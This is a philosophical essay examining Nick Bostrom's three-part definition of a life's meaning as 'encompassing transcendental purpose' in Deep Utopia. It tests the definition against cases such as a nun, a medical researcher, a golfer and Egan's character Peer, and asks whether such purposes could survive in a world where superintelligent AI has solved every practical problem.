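# Bostrom's account of the meaning of life in Deep Utopia: encompassing transcendental purpose

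## The problem before the definition: what is left to live for when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that humanity builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), does so safely, and governs the result well. He then asks what anyone would have left to live for once AI can do everything better than people can. He calls his theory of what could make a person's life meaningful in such a world "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". On this view, the meaning of a life is a purpose that fills it, that the person has strong reason to embrace, and whose justification comes from beyond everyday existence.

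### From *Letter from Utopia* to *Deep Utopia*

Bostrom studied physics, computational neuroscience and philosophy, and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. Outside philosophy he is known mostly for *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about how advanced AI could end in disaster. He had already written about the happy outcome in *Letter from Utopia* (2008), which he first drafted around 2006. In it he writes as the reader's possible future self, who begs the reader to defeat ageing and death, enlarge the mind, and raise well-being far above anything people now feel. The letter-writer sees the obstacles as mostly physical and technology as the remedy. The letter-writer has also read every library "in the blink of an eye", but Bostrom does not ask there what such a being would do next. By 2024 he had made that question his subject,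 and he now describes the challenge as "not technological but philosophical and spiritual".

Bostrom took six years to write *Deep Utopia*, in which an older and somewhat ridiculous version of himself gives a week of university lectures. Three friends attend the lectures and argue about them afterwards at the public baths. Between lectures come handouts and set readings, including the letters of a fox who wants to improve life for the woodland animals and a story about a space heater that inherits a fortune. A dean cuts the final lecture short. This format makes it hard to attribute a doctrine to Bostrom, who said in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024) that he had not written the kind of book that states a thesis and argues for it. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, notes that Bostrom hedges on several key questions.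 His three-part definition of meaning, however, is fairly exact.

Bostrom gives two reasons for taking up such a remote question now. The first is that civilisation may be nearing "a critical juncture" at which people choose what kind of future they want. He told Clearer Thinking that some group, perhaps in an AI laboratory or a government, may have to make that choice, and that he would like them to have something to read first. The second is that extreme cases show what human values consist of, which is why he compares deep utopia to a particle accelerator. In ordinary life, activities that are worth doing for their own sake are nearly always useful as well, so it is hard to tell which of the two qualities people care about. It becomes easier to tell when the usefulness is removed.

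Hammerton thinks both points are excellent but complains that Bostrom never returns to them. The points also differ in how much they depend on Bostrom's forecast. Calum Chace, who writes about AI, finds the imagined future implausible because every problem people have solved so far has uncovered new ones. If he is right, nobody needs to prepare for the choice Bostrom describes, but the particle-accelerator argument still holds, since a thought experiment can separate two values even if the future it imagines never happens.

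### What Bostrom assumes

Bostrom starts from *technological maturity*, meaning capabilities that give control over nature "close to the maximum that could be achieved in the fullness of time". Physical limits such as the speed of light still apply. A *solved world* combines mature technology with good government, and every practical problem that can be solved has been. Some wishes still go unmet, because two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world cannot both have it, however rich the world becomes. But the loser cannot catch up by working harder, since machines do all the work better and more cheaply.

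Bostrom deliberately sets aside the question of how humanity would reach a world where nothing needs doing. He grants that people must first make AI do what they intend, stop one another from using it for war and oppression, and work out what they owe to digital minds that may matter morally. He thinks most effort should go into those problems, but he asks what comes after they are solved.

In a solved world, people would live in the *post-instrumental condition*, in which no practical purpose, including self-improvement, requires human effort. Bostrom explained the danger to Clearer Thinking by comparing everyday necessities, such as earning the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton. They hold a human life in shape much as the shell holds the insect's soft parts. No human being has ever lived without such necessities, and Bostrom doesn't claim to know what a psyche would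 look like without them.

The *plastic world* goes further than the post-instrumental condition because people there can reshape their surroundings, bodies and minds at will. Bostrom calls the power to do this to oneself "autopotency". Besides the loss of reasons to act that comes with the post-instrumental condition, plasticity creates a separate problem. People can choose what they feel, so their feelings are useless as evidence of how their lives are going.

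### Shallow and deep redundancy

Most public worry about AI and purpose concerns jobs. Bostrom uses the term *shallow redundancy* for a world where humans have no paid work but leisure and private projects are still worthwhile. A few occupations might survive because customers want a human in the role. He suggested priests and politicians as examples in an interview with Johnathan Bi (2025), published as *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*. For everyone else he recommends a culture of leisure, with an education that prepares people for conversation, art, sport, nature and games. He regards the loss of jobs as a "relatively superficial" problem.

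History gives some reason to doubt that people would readily take to a life without work. Nearly a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people four to eight times richer would hardly need to work. Bostrom roughly estimates that people now work perhaps a quarter less, and they have used most of the gain to buy more things. But people since Keynes have been able to choose between leisure and income, a choice they would not have under full automation.

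In *deep redundancy*, even leisure loses its point. According to *A Solved World*, a review in Arena Magazine, Bostrom argues that many activities people value for their own sake also have a large instrumental part, and lose their appeal when that part goes. For example, someone who runs three times a week may love running, but she also runs to be fit, and in a technologically mature world tiny robots could condition her body while she slept. She could still go running in the rain, but she would no longer need to do it for fitness, which was the reason that used to get her out.

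Deep redundancy need not arrive all at once. Learning through study would also become unnecessary, though probably much later. To write a new language into a brain, a machine would have to read the state of billions or trillions of synapses and interpret what they already encode. It would then have to find changes that add the language without damaging old memories or altering the personality, and physically make them all. Bostrom told Bi that this looks like a task for mature superintelligence, and that until then reading, thinking and talking remain the best way to change one's own mind.

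Parenting is the most uncomfortable of Bostrom's examples. *AI and the meaning of life*, by Anthony Cuthbertson, quotes his suggestion that if a superintelligent system could make a perfect substitute parent, you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". The parent's effort could therefore do harm, whereas the runner's was only unnecessary. Bostrom does not treat the case as closed, since a bond between two particular people may have a value that no replacement can preserve. Chace reports another worry from the book, that even if parenting kept its point, it would occupy only a sliver of an enormously long life. This matters for a theory that requires a life's meaning to fill the life.

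### Why engineered contentment does not settle the question

If uselessness makes people in the plastic world miserable, it seems they can edit out the misery. Bostrom agrees that they could, and examines the result through Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Peer has rewired his brain so that carving chair legs thrills him, even after hundreds of thousands of perfect ones. As Chace recounts the example, Peer is never bored, yet his life is profoundly boring. Autopotency can delete boredom, which is a state of mind, but boringness is a property of the life itself, and Peer still spends his life carving chair legs.

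The same argument applies to feelings of meaning. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, points out that people often call a drug trip or a mystical vision the most meaningful experience of their lives, and that a solved world could supply such experiences on demand. He worries that the feelings would then be "objectively wrong and contemptible". Even if they aren't contemptible, the argument holds as long as they could be mistaken, in the way that a fuel gauge stuck at "full" is no evidence of how much fuel is in the tank.

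Philosophers disagree about whether feelings of meaning can be mistaken. Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher based in South Africa, surveys the field in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised 2026). Most writers agree that meaning is good for its own sake, that lives have more or less of it, and that it differs from both happiness and moral uprightness. They often illustrate its difference from happiness with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users any experiences they like. A life inside it could be very happy, but very few people think it is likely to be meaningful.

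On a *subjectivist* theory, meaning depends on the person's own attitudes. Roughly, something is meaningful for you if you seek it out and get it. This explains why absorbing work seems more meaningful than tedious work, and why meaning gives a particular person a reason to get up in the morning. It also avoids having to find a place in nature for values that exist independently of anyone's mind. The view was dominant in the mid-twentieth century. A difficult case for it is a man who devotes himself to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head and succeeds, because the theory implies that his life is meaningful. Some subjectivists accept this. Others look for a more demanding attitude than simple wanting, such as a desire so central to someone's identity that it makes life worth continuing.

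*Objectivist* theories hold that a life's meaning does not depend only on what the person wants or feels, so objectivists can say that the hair-counter cares about the wrong thing. Few of them ignore attitudes altogether. The philosopher Susan Wolf, for example, writes, "Meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness."

Much of Bostrom's problem depends on whether subjectivism or objectivism about meaning is true. If a simple subjectivism is true, the plastic world has no shortage of meaning, because anyone can edit herself into wanting what she already has, and Peer's life has plenty of it. A subjectivist who ties meaning to being true to oneself might object to a desire that its owner recently installed, so self-editing may not satisfy every subjectivist. Still, a solved world is mainly a problem for objectivists, and Bostrom addresses their version of it.

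### Metz's theory and the production of value

Metz is the objectivist Bostrom examines most closely. In *Précis of Meaning in Life*, Metz (2015) summarises the theory of his 2013 book, which holds that a life is especially meaningful insofar as the person exercises reason in a robust and sophisticated way and directs it towards the basic conditions of human existence. A condition is basic, or "fundamental", when it accounts for much else. Gravity and light account for much of the environment people live in, communication and labour for much of the development of the species, and character for much of how a single person lives. The theory gives a natural explanation of why Einstein's life seems meaningful and the hair-counter's does not, because Einstein studied space and time, which, unlike a hair count, explain a great deal about human existence.

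Metz also holds that meaning belongs to whole lives as well as to their parts, so two lives with equally good episodes can differ in meaning because of how the episodes connect. The usual example is a life in which bad years lead to good ones through personal growth. Chace describes this element as an arc of overall improvement and lists it alongside originality and helping others. (He also attributes encompassing transcendental purpose to Metz, but the idea is Bostrom's.) Such an arc looks possible in a solved world, at least for a while, though improvement through brain editing may not be the kind of growth people had in mind.

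Hammerton reports that Bostrom reads Metz as requiring a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value in the world. The requirement to produce value causes the problem, because people can no longer meet it under deep redundancy. Whatever they might discover, cure or build, a machine has already done it or would do it better.

The objection makes Metz's commitment to this requirement sound clearer than it is. In his own summary, people can engage with fundamental conditions by discovering them, protecting them, or respecting and appreciating them. Deep redundancy threatens discovery and protection but not appreciation. But a critical review, *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, holds that such a theory should capture the intuition that bringing about final value in oneself, such as virtue or excellence, particularly enhances meaning. The worry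 also applies to objectivist theories more broadly, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, characteristically make meaning a matter of exercising agency. It has less force against those that count deliberating, or seeing things in a certain way, as exercising agency.

Nor does "she produced nothing" follow from "a machine would have done it better". A woman who bakes a loaf has made a loaf, even if a machine could have baked a better one. Some philosophers have similarly argued that if the universe already contains infinite value, nobody can add to the total, and so no life has meaning. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a person may get meaning from being the *source* of some value, whether or not the total rises. On that view, the baker could still get meaning from her baking. The reply helps the parent less, because she is the source of her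 child's care but also, if Bostrom's example is right, of a small harm that the machine would have avoided.

Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good should not be enough, and his own definition does not require a person to produce any value.

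## The 2024 definition, condition by condition

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom proposes that a purpose is the meaning of a person S's life if and only if (i) it is encompassing for S, (ii) S has strong reason to embrace it, and (iii) the reason comes from "a context of justification that is external to S's mundane existence". A *context of justification* is the body of considerations that supplies the reason, such as a religion or a moral cause. *Mundane existence* is S's everyday life and concerns.

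Chace mistakenly credits the theory to Metz, an easy error to make because Bostrom discusses Metz before giving his own definition. Metz's theory, unlike Bostrom's, does not require a purpose that fills a person's life. Hammerton, who has published on the nature of meaning, says Bostrom developed the new theory from familiar elements "put together in a somewhat original way".

Hammerton doesn't name the elements, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some likely candidates. These include the old religious view that a life gets its meaning from a purpose assigned by God, and Charles Taylor's idea that meaning comes from devotion to goods of a higher kind. Neil Levy's idea that meaning involves transcending one's limits is also close. The encyclopedia lists Bostrom's book among works that apply ideas about meaning to special topics, along with essays on genetic enhancement and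 the midlife crisis. That undersells the book a little, since its three-condition definition is a theory of meaning even if it was developed for a special topic.

### What the conditions require

A candidate for the meaning of a life must first be a purpose. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Bostrom described a purpose as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's different capabilities. A pleasant state of mind is therefore not a purpose, however long it lasts. In the same interview, he said that the traditional picture of heaven, the contemplation of God's perfect goodness, offers rich experience but that activity and purpose would still have to be added. Yet Hammerton reads the definition as allowing meaning to come from loving and appreciating the good. They can both be right if a person can work at appreciation, which seems possible, since someone can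 spend decades learning to see the good in difficult people.

An *encompassing purpose* takes up much of a person's time, energy and attention. A man who visits his grandmother every Sunday has an excellent reason to go, but the visits take up too little of his life to be its meaning. The same purpose can fill one person's life and be a sideline in another's. Hours are probably not the only measure. The only doctor on a remote island may spend most evenings reading novels, yet her job decides where she lives and how much she can drink.

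Condition (ii) concerns whether a person has good grounds for taking up the purpose, not whether she feels drawn to it. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that engineered bliss feels like cheating, and that a lot depends on how one defines cheating. Condition (ii) begins to rule out such cheating. The hair-counter may feel that nothing matters more than his hair, but it is hard to see what good reason he has to give his life to it. The reason must also be strong. A reason that justifies an afternoon of stamp-collecting may not justify forty years of it, because an encompassing purpose, as described in condition (i), crowds out most of what a person could otherwise have done.

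Condition (iii) is unusual because it concerns where a reason comes from. Someone who works sixty hours a week to pay off a mortgage has an encompassing purpose and a strong reason to pursue it, but the reason comes from everyday needs. It isn't obvious why that should matter so much. Part of the answer seems to lie in the role Bostrom gives meaning in *Deep Utopia*, where he writes that it keeps people motivated when "immediate reward is not forthcoming" and that this motivation is partly independent of their immediate circumstances. A reason based on everyday needs disappears when those needs do. If the mortgage-payer won the lottery, he would lose his reason to work, while a colleague who does the same job because she thinks justice demands it would still have hers if she won.

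The three conditions can be applied to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever. In a Goodreads review of the book, Seth Benzell reports that Bostrom goes through several variations on the myth and invites the reader to judge what would make such a life meaningful. In the original story, the rolling is as encompassing as an activity can be, but Sisyphus has no reason to embrace it. If each stone were used to build a hospital for people in the next valley, he would have a reason, and it would come from outside his own routine.

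The third condition also excludes much of what people usually mention. According to Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, most people asked about the meaning of life name the most meaningful parts of their own lives, such as love and family. A mother who has spent twenty years raising her children has an encompassing purpose and about as strong a reason for it as anyone has. But the condition requires that her reason come from outside everyday life, and on a plain reading it doesn't, because family is close to the centre of everyday life.

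A defender of Bostrom could reply that the children matter in themselves, whatever their mother's daily concerns, and that this moral fact lies outside her mundane existence. The mother would then satisfy condition (iii), but the condition would become much easier to meet, because one can redescribe nearly any strong reason to care for someone in the same way. Without the reply, the theory implies that raising children cannot be the meaning of a life, which many people will count against it.

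### Whether "transcendental" means supernatural

Bostrom uses "transcendental" to refer to what lies beyond everyday life, a simpler sense than Kant's technical one, which concerns what makes experience possible. Chace explains it as serving a purpose beyond one's mundane life, but the definition requires only that the reason lie beyond it. A monk's purpose could qualify even if it consisted almost entirely of growing vegetables and washing floors, as long as his reason for doing so came from beyond everyday life.

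None of the three conditions mentions God, a soul or an afterlife. A religious purpose can satisfy them, but it seems that a secular moral cause, such as the abolition of slavery, can too. On the most influential religious theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a life is meaningful if and only if the person fulfils a purpose that God has assigned. Bostrom's definition is much broader, since it does not require anyone to have assigned the purpose or the person to fulfil it.

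A religious philosopher could still accept all three conditions and add that only God can supply the reasons they require. One common argument is that binding moral rules, or any objective values, could not exist without God. An atheist who found that argument convincing would have to conclude that no life has a meaning in Bostrom's sense. The encyclopedia attributes a similar view to Albert Camus, who thought that meaning would require something spiritual and that nothing spiritual exists. Bostrom's definition is compatible with the religious view, the atheist one, and the view that ordinary moral reasons are enough.

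### Four illustrations

Golf and Peer both come from Bostrom's wider discussion. A nun and a medical researcher are useful comparisons, and the simplest place to start is with how all four would live today.

The nun has vowed to serve God. Prayer and work for the convent fill her day, and God, if he exists, is well outside her everyday concerns. It is less clear whether she has strong reason to embrace her purpose. If reasons depend on the facts and there is no God, she does not have the reason she thinks she has. If they depend on the evidence available to her, she might have a strong reason even if there is no God. The same puzzle arises when a doctor prescribes a drug that every test has found safe, and it harms the patient. Some philosophers would say that the doctor had good reason to prescribe it, others that she only appeared to, and Bostrom's wording is compatible with both views.

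A researcher who seeks a cure for a fatal childhood disease avoids the problem about God. Her reason comes from the suffering of children she will mostly never meet, and her work fills her life. She can also want a salary and enjoy beating a rival laboratory, provided that these aren't her only strong reasons. She is probably the clearest case of someone with a meaning in Bostrom's sense, but it is unclear how strong her reason is. *Deep Utopia* describes a free-rider problem in large groups, where each person's contribution usually makes little difference to whether the shared mission succeeds. Thousands of others may be working on the same disease, so her reason could be rather weak if it is only as strong as the difference she personally makes. It is much stronger if the mission's importance gives a reason to everyone who takes part.

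The full-time golfer puts in the same hours as the researcher. As Bostrom explained to Clearer Thinking, a golfer adopts an arbitrary goal, getting a ball into a sequence of 18 holes, and makes limits on how she can do it part of the goal. Otherwise she could carry the ball round and drop it in each hole by hand. This is an *artificial purpose*, one that a person adopts to have something to pursue. She may have good reasons to play, because she loves the game and earns her living from it, but those reasons belong to her everyday life. She therefore seems to fail condition (iii) even if she meets condition (ii).

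I would be less sure of that verdict if excellence has a value of its own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives becoming an excellent dancer as an example of something that can add meaning to a life but has nothing to do with morality. If excellence in dance is worth achieving regardless of what the dancer wants, the same may be true of excellence in golf, and a golfer would then have a reason to pursue it that doesn't depend on her own concerns. A golfer who plays to raise money for famine relief is a simpler case, because famine relief is the candidate for the meaning of her life and golf is only her way of pursuing it.

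Peer, the carver of chair legs, meets condition (i) more completely than any of the others. Whether he meets condition (ii) depends on where reasons come from. If they come from desires, he has as strong a reason to carve as a desire can give. He fails condition (iii) either way, because only a setting in his own mind makes chair legs appealing to him. An advantage of the definition is that Bostrom can deny that carving chair legs is the meaning of Peer's life without first showing that values exist independently of anyone's mind.

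Peer might still get round it by rewiring himself again so that he believed a god had commanded him to carve. If a sincere belief is enough to give someone a reason, he would then have a reason from beyond his everyday life. Bostrom could exclude him by disqualifying beliefs that people install in themselves. He could also say that only facts give people reasons, but if there is no God, that would exclude the nun as well.

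### Gaps in the wording

Condition (ii) requires a person to *have reason* to embrace the purpose, but it is unclear whether she must actually embrace it. A woman whose family forced her into a convent might spend every day in God's service and, if God exists, have strong reason to do so. Her life would then seem to meet all three conditions even if she hates it. Wolf would deny that this life is meaningful, because she thinks meaning also requires subjective attraction. Bostrom could perhaps reply that the purpose takes up the woman's time but not her energy and attention, and so is not encompassing for her.

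The opposite case is an heir who spends his days at the races. He has strong moral reason to help fight malaria, and the fight would fill his life if he joined it. If that were enough to make the purpose encompassing, he would have a meaning he had never noticed, and probably several, since he has equally strong reason to fight famine. It is more natural to read condition (i) as requiring that the purpose actually fills the person's life.

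Even on that reading, a life might have two meanings. For example, a woman could run a hospital for thirty years and then live in a monastery for thirty more. Bostrom defines "the meaning" of a life, which suggests that there is only one, but the conditions don't guarantee this. One could say that she served a single larger purpose throughout, such as doing God's will, but almost any two purposes can be counted as one if they are described vaguely enough.

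Under Bostrom's definition, a life also either has meaning or doesn't, although most philosophers think that lives can have more or less of it. Purposes can be more or less encompassing and reasons more or less strong, so someone could try to build a scale from the two, but would have to decide how to weigh them against each other, for instance when comparing a full-time campaigner for a fairly good cause with a part-time campaigner for an overwhelmingly important one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers also think that gratuitous cruelty can subtract from a life's meaning, but the definition doesn't allow for negative amounts of meaning.

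The choice of a theory of reasons makes the largest difference. On some theories, a person's reasons depend on what she wants, or would want if well informed and thinking clearly, while on others, certain facts give people reasons whatever they want. A man might devote his life to hunting heretics because his creed requires it. Persecution is the meaning of his life if his deepest desires can give him strong reason to pursue it, but not if his victims' suffering outweighs anything he wants. Most philosophers think meaning is good for its own sake, so they would presumably prefer a theory of reasons that excludes this case.

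No condition requires success or making a difference, so the search for a cure can be the meaning of the researcher's life even if she never finds one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the reception of Van Gogh's paintings as a reason for thinking a life can gain meaning after it has ended. On Bostrom's definition, painting could have been the meaning of Van Gogh's life even if every canvas had burned. Condition (ii) may still require some prospect of success, because people seldom have strong reason to pursue what they cannot possibly achieve. If the researcher learned that no cure could exist, she would lose her reason to look for one, though she could still have strong reason to comfort the patients.

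Someone who accepts the whole definition still won't know what the meaning of her life is. Bostrom specifies what such a purpose would have to be like, but the dean stops the final lecture before he gives a definite answer. Bostrom may not think that a single answer exists. In a passage quoted by Chace, he compares asking someone the meaning of life to asking them to recommend a shoe size. He adds that this is especially clear if people are not living in a simulation, presumably because the makers of a simulation might have had one purpose in mind for everybody inside it. Even then, condition (ii) would require a person to have strong reason to devote her life to that purpose, and someone created to test soft-drink advertisements would not obviously have such a reason.

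## Whether such a purpose can exist in a solved world

Of the nun, the medical researcher, the golfer and Peer, only the researcher has a meaning that technology alone can take away. Suppose an AI cures the childhood disease she studies. She could go on running experiments, so the search would still fill her life, but the children whose suffering gave her a reason to search would be well. She would then fail condition (ii), which requires strong reason to embrace the purpose. She would probably fail it even before the cure arrived, because once a machine could search faster than she could, she would help the children most by handing over her laboratory.

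She can't move on to another disease, because a solved world has none left to cure. Famine and slavery are gone too, as are most of the other problems that people without a religion have devoted their lives to solving. While strangers needed help, a secular person could fairly easily meet condition (iii), which requires the reason to come from outside everyday life.

Pure science may not provide a strong purpose either. Steve Jurvetson, an American venture capitalist, argues in a review on steve.blog (2024) that ideas will never run out because every idea recombines earlier ones. Bostrom suspects that the important ones might run out. He predicts that objective interestingness will probably peak around the arrival of superintelligence, stay very high for perhaps a decade, and then sink below the level of even the stagnant periods of human history. Jurvetson thinks this is patently false.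 But Bostrom also expects other minds to be far better than human ones at finding new truths. If they are, even an endless supply of discoveries wouldn't give a human researcher strong reason to make a few of them slowly.

She could try to become one of those minds. To be the best available at some task, she would probably have to start transforming herself early and "proceed at close to maximal speed", according to a passage quoted on steve.blog. In a Goodreads review, James wonders whether a person could get that far without giving up something as important as consciousness.

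Whether the nun would still have her purpose in a solved world depends on whether her religion is true. A machine could grow the convent's vegetables, but, as Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten, nobody can build a robot to go to church for us at Easter. If God wants the nun's prayers, he presumably wants them from her rather than from a machine.

Technology might change how much the nun knows. Alexander asks what would happen if people became intelligent enough to work out which religion, if any, is correct. If they established that there is no God, she would fail condition (ii) whether reasons depend on the facts or on her evidence, because the two would now agree. If they established that her religion is true, Alexander fears that worship would become like doing one's taxes, a routine for appeasing a higher power. She might well miss the mystery, but her reason to serve God would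 be more secure than ever. The tax comparison is therefore a worry about how religious life would feel, unless her religion prizes faith without proof. In that case, certainty would make part of her purpose impossible.

Alexander also asks how anyone could pray without unmet needs, or atone after using neurotechnology to remove the inclination to sin. A nun in that position could still offer praise and thanks, but these might not fill her day as fully as the old routine did, which bears on condition (i).

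The golfer and Peer failed condition (iii) before the world changed and still do. The golfer may lose her prize money, but she can keep playing because her goal always included using a golf club. Peer is extremely well suited to a plastic world, where anyone can acquire a passion for woodwork.

### Loving the good without having to work at it

Metz's theory, as Bostrom reads it, requires people to produce value, which they can no longer do once machines do everything better. Hammerton reports Bostrom's reply that people could still be virtuous, and love and appreciate the good around them, and that deep utopia would offer better opportunities for this than the present world. There would be more good to appreciate, and people could improve their ability to appreciate it. One of Alexander's examples is a reader who acquires the critical refinement of Harold Bloom, the American literary critic,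 and then goes on to art as far beyond present-day humans as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog.

A man might make this his life by listening to string quartets, reading widely, and paying close attention to the kindness of his neighbours. He seems to meet condition (iii), since the quartets are good whatever his daily concerns are. They also take up his time and attention. But he may not have a *purpose* at all, because Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that a purpose takes effort over time.

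Today the man could answer that appreciation is hard work, and that he needed ten years to hear what was going on in the late Beethoven quartets. In a plastic world he could have a trained ear by the evening. He might still choose to learn the slow way, but if he does so only to have something to work at, he is in the same position as the golfer who won't pick up the ball. Technology has left him everything he loves but made his effort optional. By the interview's description, that effort was part of what made his love a purpose.

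Bostrom may not be committed to that description. He introduced it in the interview with "if you think of purpose as", and the book seems to use a looser one. In James's paraphrase, a purpose is a medium-sized or large goal that would be good to achieve and that suits the person's capabilities. James doesn't mention effort, though a reader's notes could easily have left it out. Jurvetson quotes Bostrom as separating aims, which everyone has, from goals, which many people have, and missions, which few do. That also suggests that Bostrom is thinking more about the size of an undertaking than its difficulty. On this looser account, the man could have the goal of loving the good as fully as it deserves, and he might never finish.

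Dropping the requirement of effort is hard to reconcile with something else Bostrom told Clearer Thinking, that a utopia with nothing but blissful contemplation would still lack activity and purpose. If contemplation can be a purpose without effort, it is unclear why purpose would be missing, and if it can't, the man with the quartets has no purpose either. The simplest solution is to say that love involves doing things. A man who loves his neighbours will visit them when they are lonely as well as admire their kindness. The question is then whether a solved world would still have any visits that only he could make.

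### Pleasure, experience, activity and games

James lists five things that Bostrom thinks could support a good life in utopia: pleasure, "experience texture", activity valued for itself, artificial purpose, and "sociocultural entanglement", meaning a person's ties to other people, traditions and communities. Bostrom adds them one at a time to answer the worry that utopian lives would be empty, but a life can be far from empty and still lack meaning in his sense.

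Pleasure is the clearest example. Bostrom suggested to Clearer Thinking that it "might ultimately be the most important single thing" about utopia, and he thinks people who look down on it might change their minds if they could try what mature technology would offer. But a feeling is not a purpose, so pleasure makes a life better without meeting condition (i).

Experience texture is the content that accompanies pleasure, such as the beauty of a landscape or the truth of a theorem. It can contribute to meaning only if appreciation can be a purpose. It might also run out. According to Alexander, Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would exhaust all possible art, and suggests that she could adjust her interests to notice ever finer distinctions. Humbler pleasures are less likely to run out. Bostrom thinks that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may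 be as valuable as one drunk a century earlier. Such pleasures don't give anyone a mission, but Bostrom argues that they could make up for a shortage of meaning. Hammerton replies that this argument needs an account of how to weigh the different goods in a life against one another, which Bostrom doesn't give.

Activity valued for itself can fill a life. James used to imagine that he would spend utopia playing video games with his friends and building Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy. But machines could collect the energy without him, and he could switch on the enjoyment directly, so the only reason left was to do something with his friends for its own sake. He could accept that, though he found pushing Sisyphus's boulder with them forever much less appealing. If his only reason is that he likes the activity, he doesn't meet condition (iii). He might meet it if some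 activities, such as playing music superbly, are worth doing regardless of what anyone wants.

Artificial purposes add a goal and some rules. Climbers know that a helicopter could take them up Everest, and they climb anyway, so it shouldn't matter much if a machine could carry them up faster. Climbing could meet condition (i), and a climber might have good reason to do it, but she invented the goal herself, and it is hard to find a reason for it outside her own life.

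Alexander doubts that sport would survive for long. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could tell a weightlifter how much she would be able to lift next year, and gold would go to whichever of the few most genetically gifted athletes never missed a training session. If athletes competed in robot bodies, the richest would buy the win. Team games would be harder to predict, though a model might still give the Red Sox a 78.6% chance of winning. This is a good objection to sport as an example of what people would enjoy, but not to the definition, which doesn't require an uncertain outcome and so leaves room for activities like a monk's services, where he knows how each one will end.

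Alexander is most enthusiastic about a suggestion Bostrom makes almost in passing, for "utopia-free zones" where machines don't rescue anyone and a climber who falls into a crevasse dies. Alexander extends the idea to farms where people go hungry if the corn fails. Such zones would make effort necessary again, but the farmer fails condition (iii) because working to eat is as everyday a reason as working to pay off a mortgage. A volunteer who spends her life pulling strangers out of crevasses is a much better candidate, because they will die without her help, even though they chose the danger.

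### When only one person will do

Bostrom puts most of his hope for *natural purposes* in social and cultural ties. A natural purpose is a goal that calls for a person's own effort and that nobody invented just to give that person something to do. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he imagines a person A who wants B to have what B wants, while B wants A to do a certain thing personally. A can't pass the task to a machine, because then B wouldn't get what B wants. Spencer Greenberg, the interviewer, compared this to a wedding speech. An AI might write an excellent one, but the couple could still be disappointed that their friend had put no thought into it.

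A wedding speech is too small to be the meaning of a life, so suppose that B wants A to master the cello by ordinary practice. The practice could take up much of A's time and energy, which would satisfy condition (i).

Condition (ii) is less certain, because people in a plastic world can edit their wishes. If A turned out to hate the cello, B could delete the wish and both would be content. A's reason to practise is therefore only as strong as B's reason to keep the wish. A would have very little reason if the wish were a passing whim, but more if B's father had built the cello and nobody had played it since he died. Relationships can provide strong reasons of this kind. Bostrom told Bi that if a robot secretly replaced a parent and nobody ever noticed, something of value might still be lost, since people care whether their relationships are what they seem.

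Condition (iii) is also a problem. If B is A's wife, her wish is very much part of A's everyday life, so A faces the same difficulty as the mother whose purpose is her children. If B is a stranger, the wish comes from outside A's everyday life, but A probably has less reason to care about it. The example shows that someone could still need A in a solved world, but not that being needed would give A's life a meaning on Bostrom's definition.

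Bostrom concedes that the case of A and B is "a bit hokey", and Alexander finds this kind of solution "a little gimmicky". In Alexander's version, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber can make a difference to somebody. In James's example, a friend arranges to be dropped into a pool of lava unless you prove a theorem without help from an AI. James calls this an artificial purpose, which seems right, since the friend set it up to give you something to do.

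But your reason to prove the theorem is real, because your friend will burn if you don't. Condition (iii) concerns where your reason comes from and doesn't address why anyone is dangling over lava in the first place. If the theorem took forty years and the person over the lava were a stranger, the arrangement could meet all three conditions, yet few people would call it the meaning of your life. The complaint about gimmicks therefore applies to the definition as well as to the example. Bostrom could add a condition that nobody created the need in order to supply the purpose. But some believers think God sets people tasks for the good of their souls, and this condition would disqualify those tasks too.

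Alexander thinks that playing in a competition your community cares about, such as the World Cup, is a more natural version of the same idea. The fans didn't start caring in order to give the players a purpose. He also notes that Bostrom barely discusses politics. For example, someone would have to decide whether a climber dying in a utopia-free zone may call for help after promising not to. A machine might reason about that better than any citizen, but people could have good grounds for wanting to decide it themselves. A campaigner who devoted her life to the question would have a reason based on what people owe one another, and she seems to meet all three conditions.

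### Traditions and quiet values

Traditions work like the case of A and B, except that the wish is older and more people share it. Bostrom argues that a community that built robots to perform its rituals would not have kept the tradition going. In James's terms, social ties come with "agent-relative" rules, which specify who has to do something as well as what has to happen. Alexander gives the example of a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which nobody else's descendants can do for them.

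One example is a woman who has learned by heart an epic that her people have passed from teacher to pupil for forty generations. It takes nine days to recite, and by custom neither a recording nor a machine-installed memory counts. Learning, performing and teaching it fill her life. Her reason for doing so comes from the dead who preserved the poem and the pupils who will carry it on, most of whom she will never meet. She is probably the best secular candidate for a life with a meaning in a solved world. The doubt concerns condition (ii), because keeping an old poem alive is a fine thing to do but isn't obviously a strong enough reason to spend a whole life on it.

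Bostrom's idea of "quiet values" is partly an answer to that doubt. He told Clearer Thinking that pain, injustice and the need to earn a living hide subtler reasons, as the sun hides the stars at noon. If those pressures were gone, people could attend to things like honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. Bostrom expects aesthetic reasons to matter particularly, because the significance of a work of art often depends on who made it and how. Lives might become more like artworks that people would have to make for themselves. He thinks it would then be right to give subtler reasons more weight, as pupils widen at night to let in more light.

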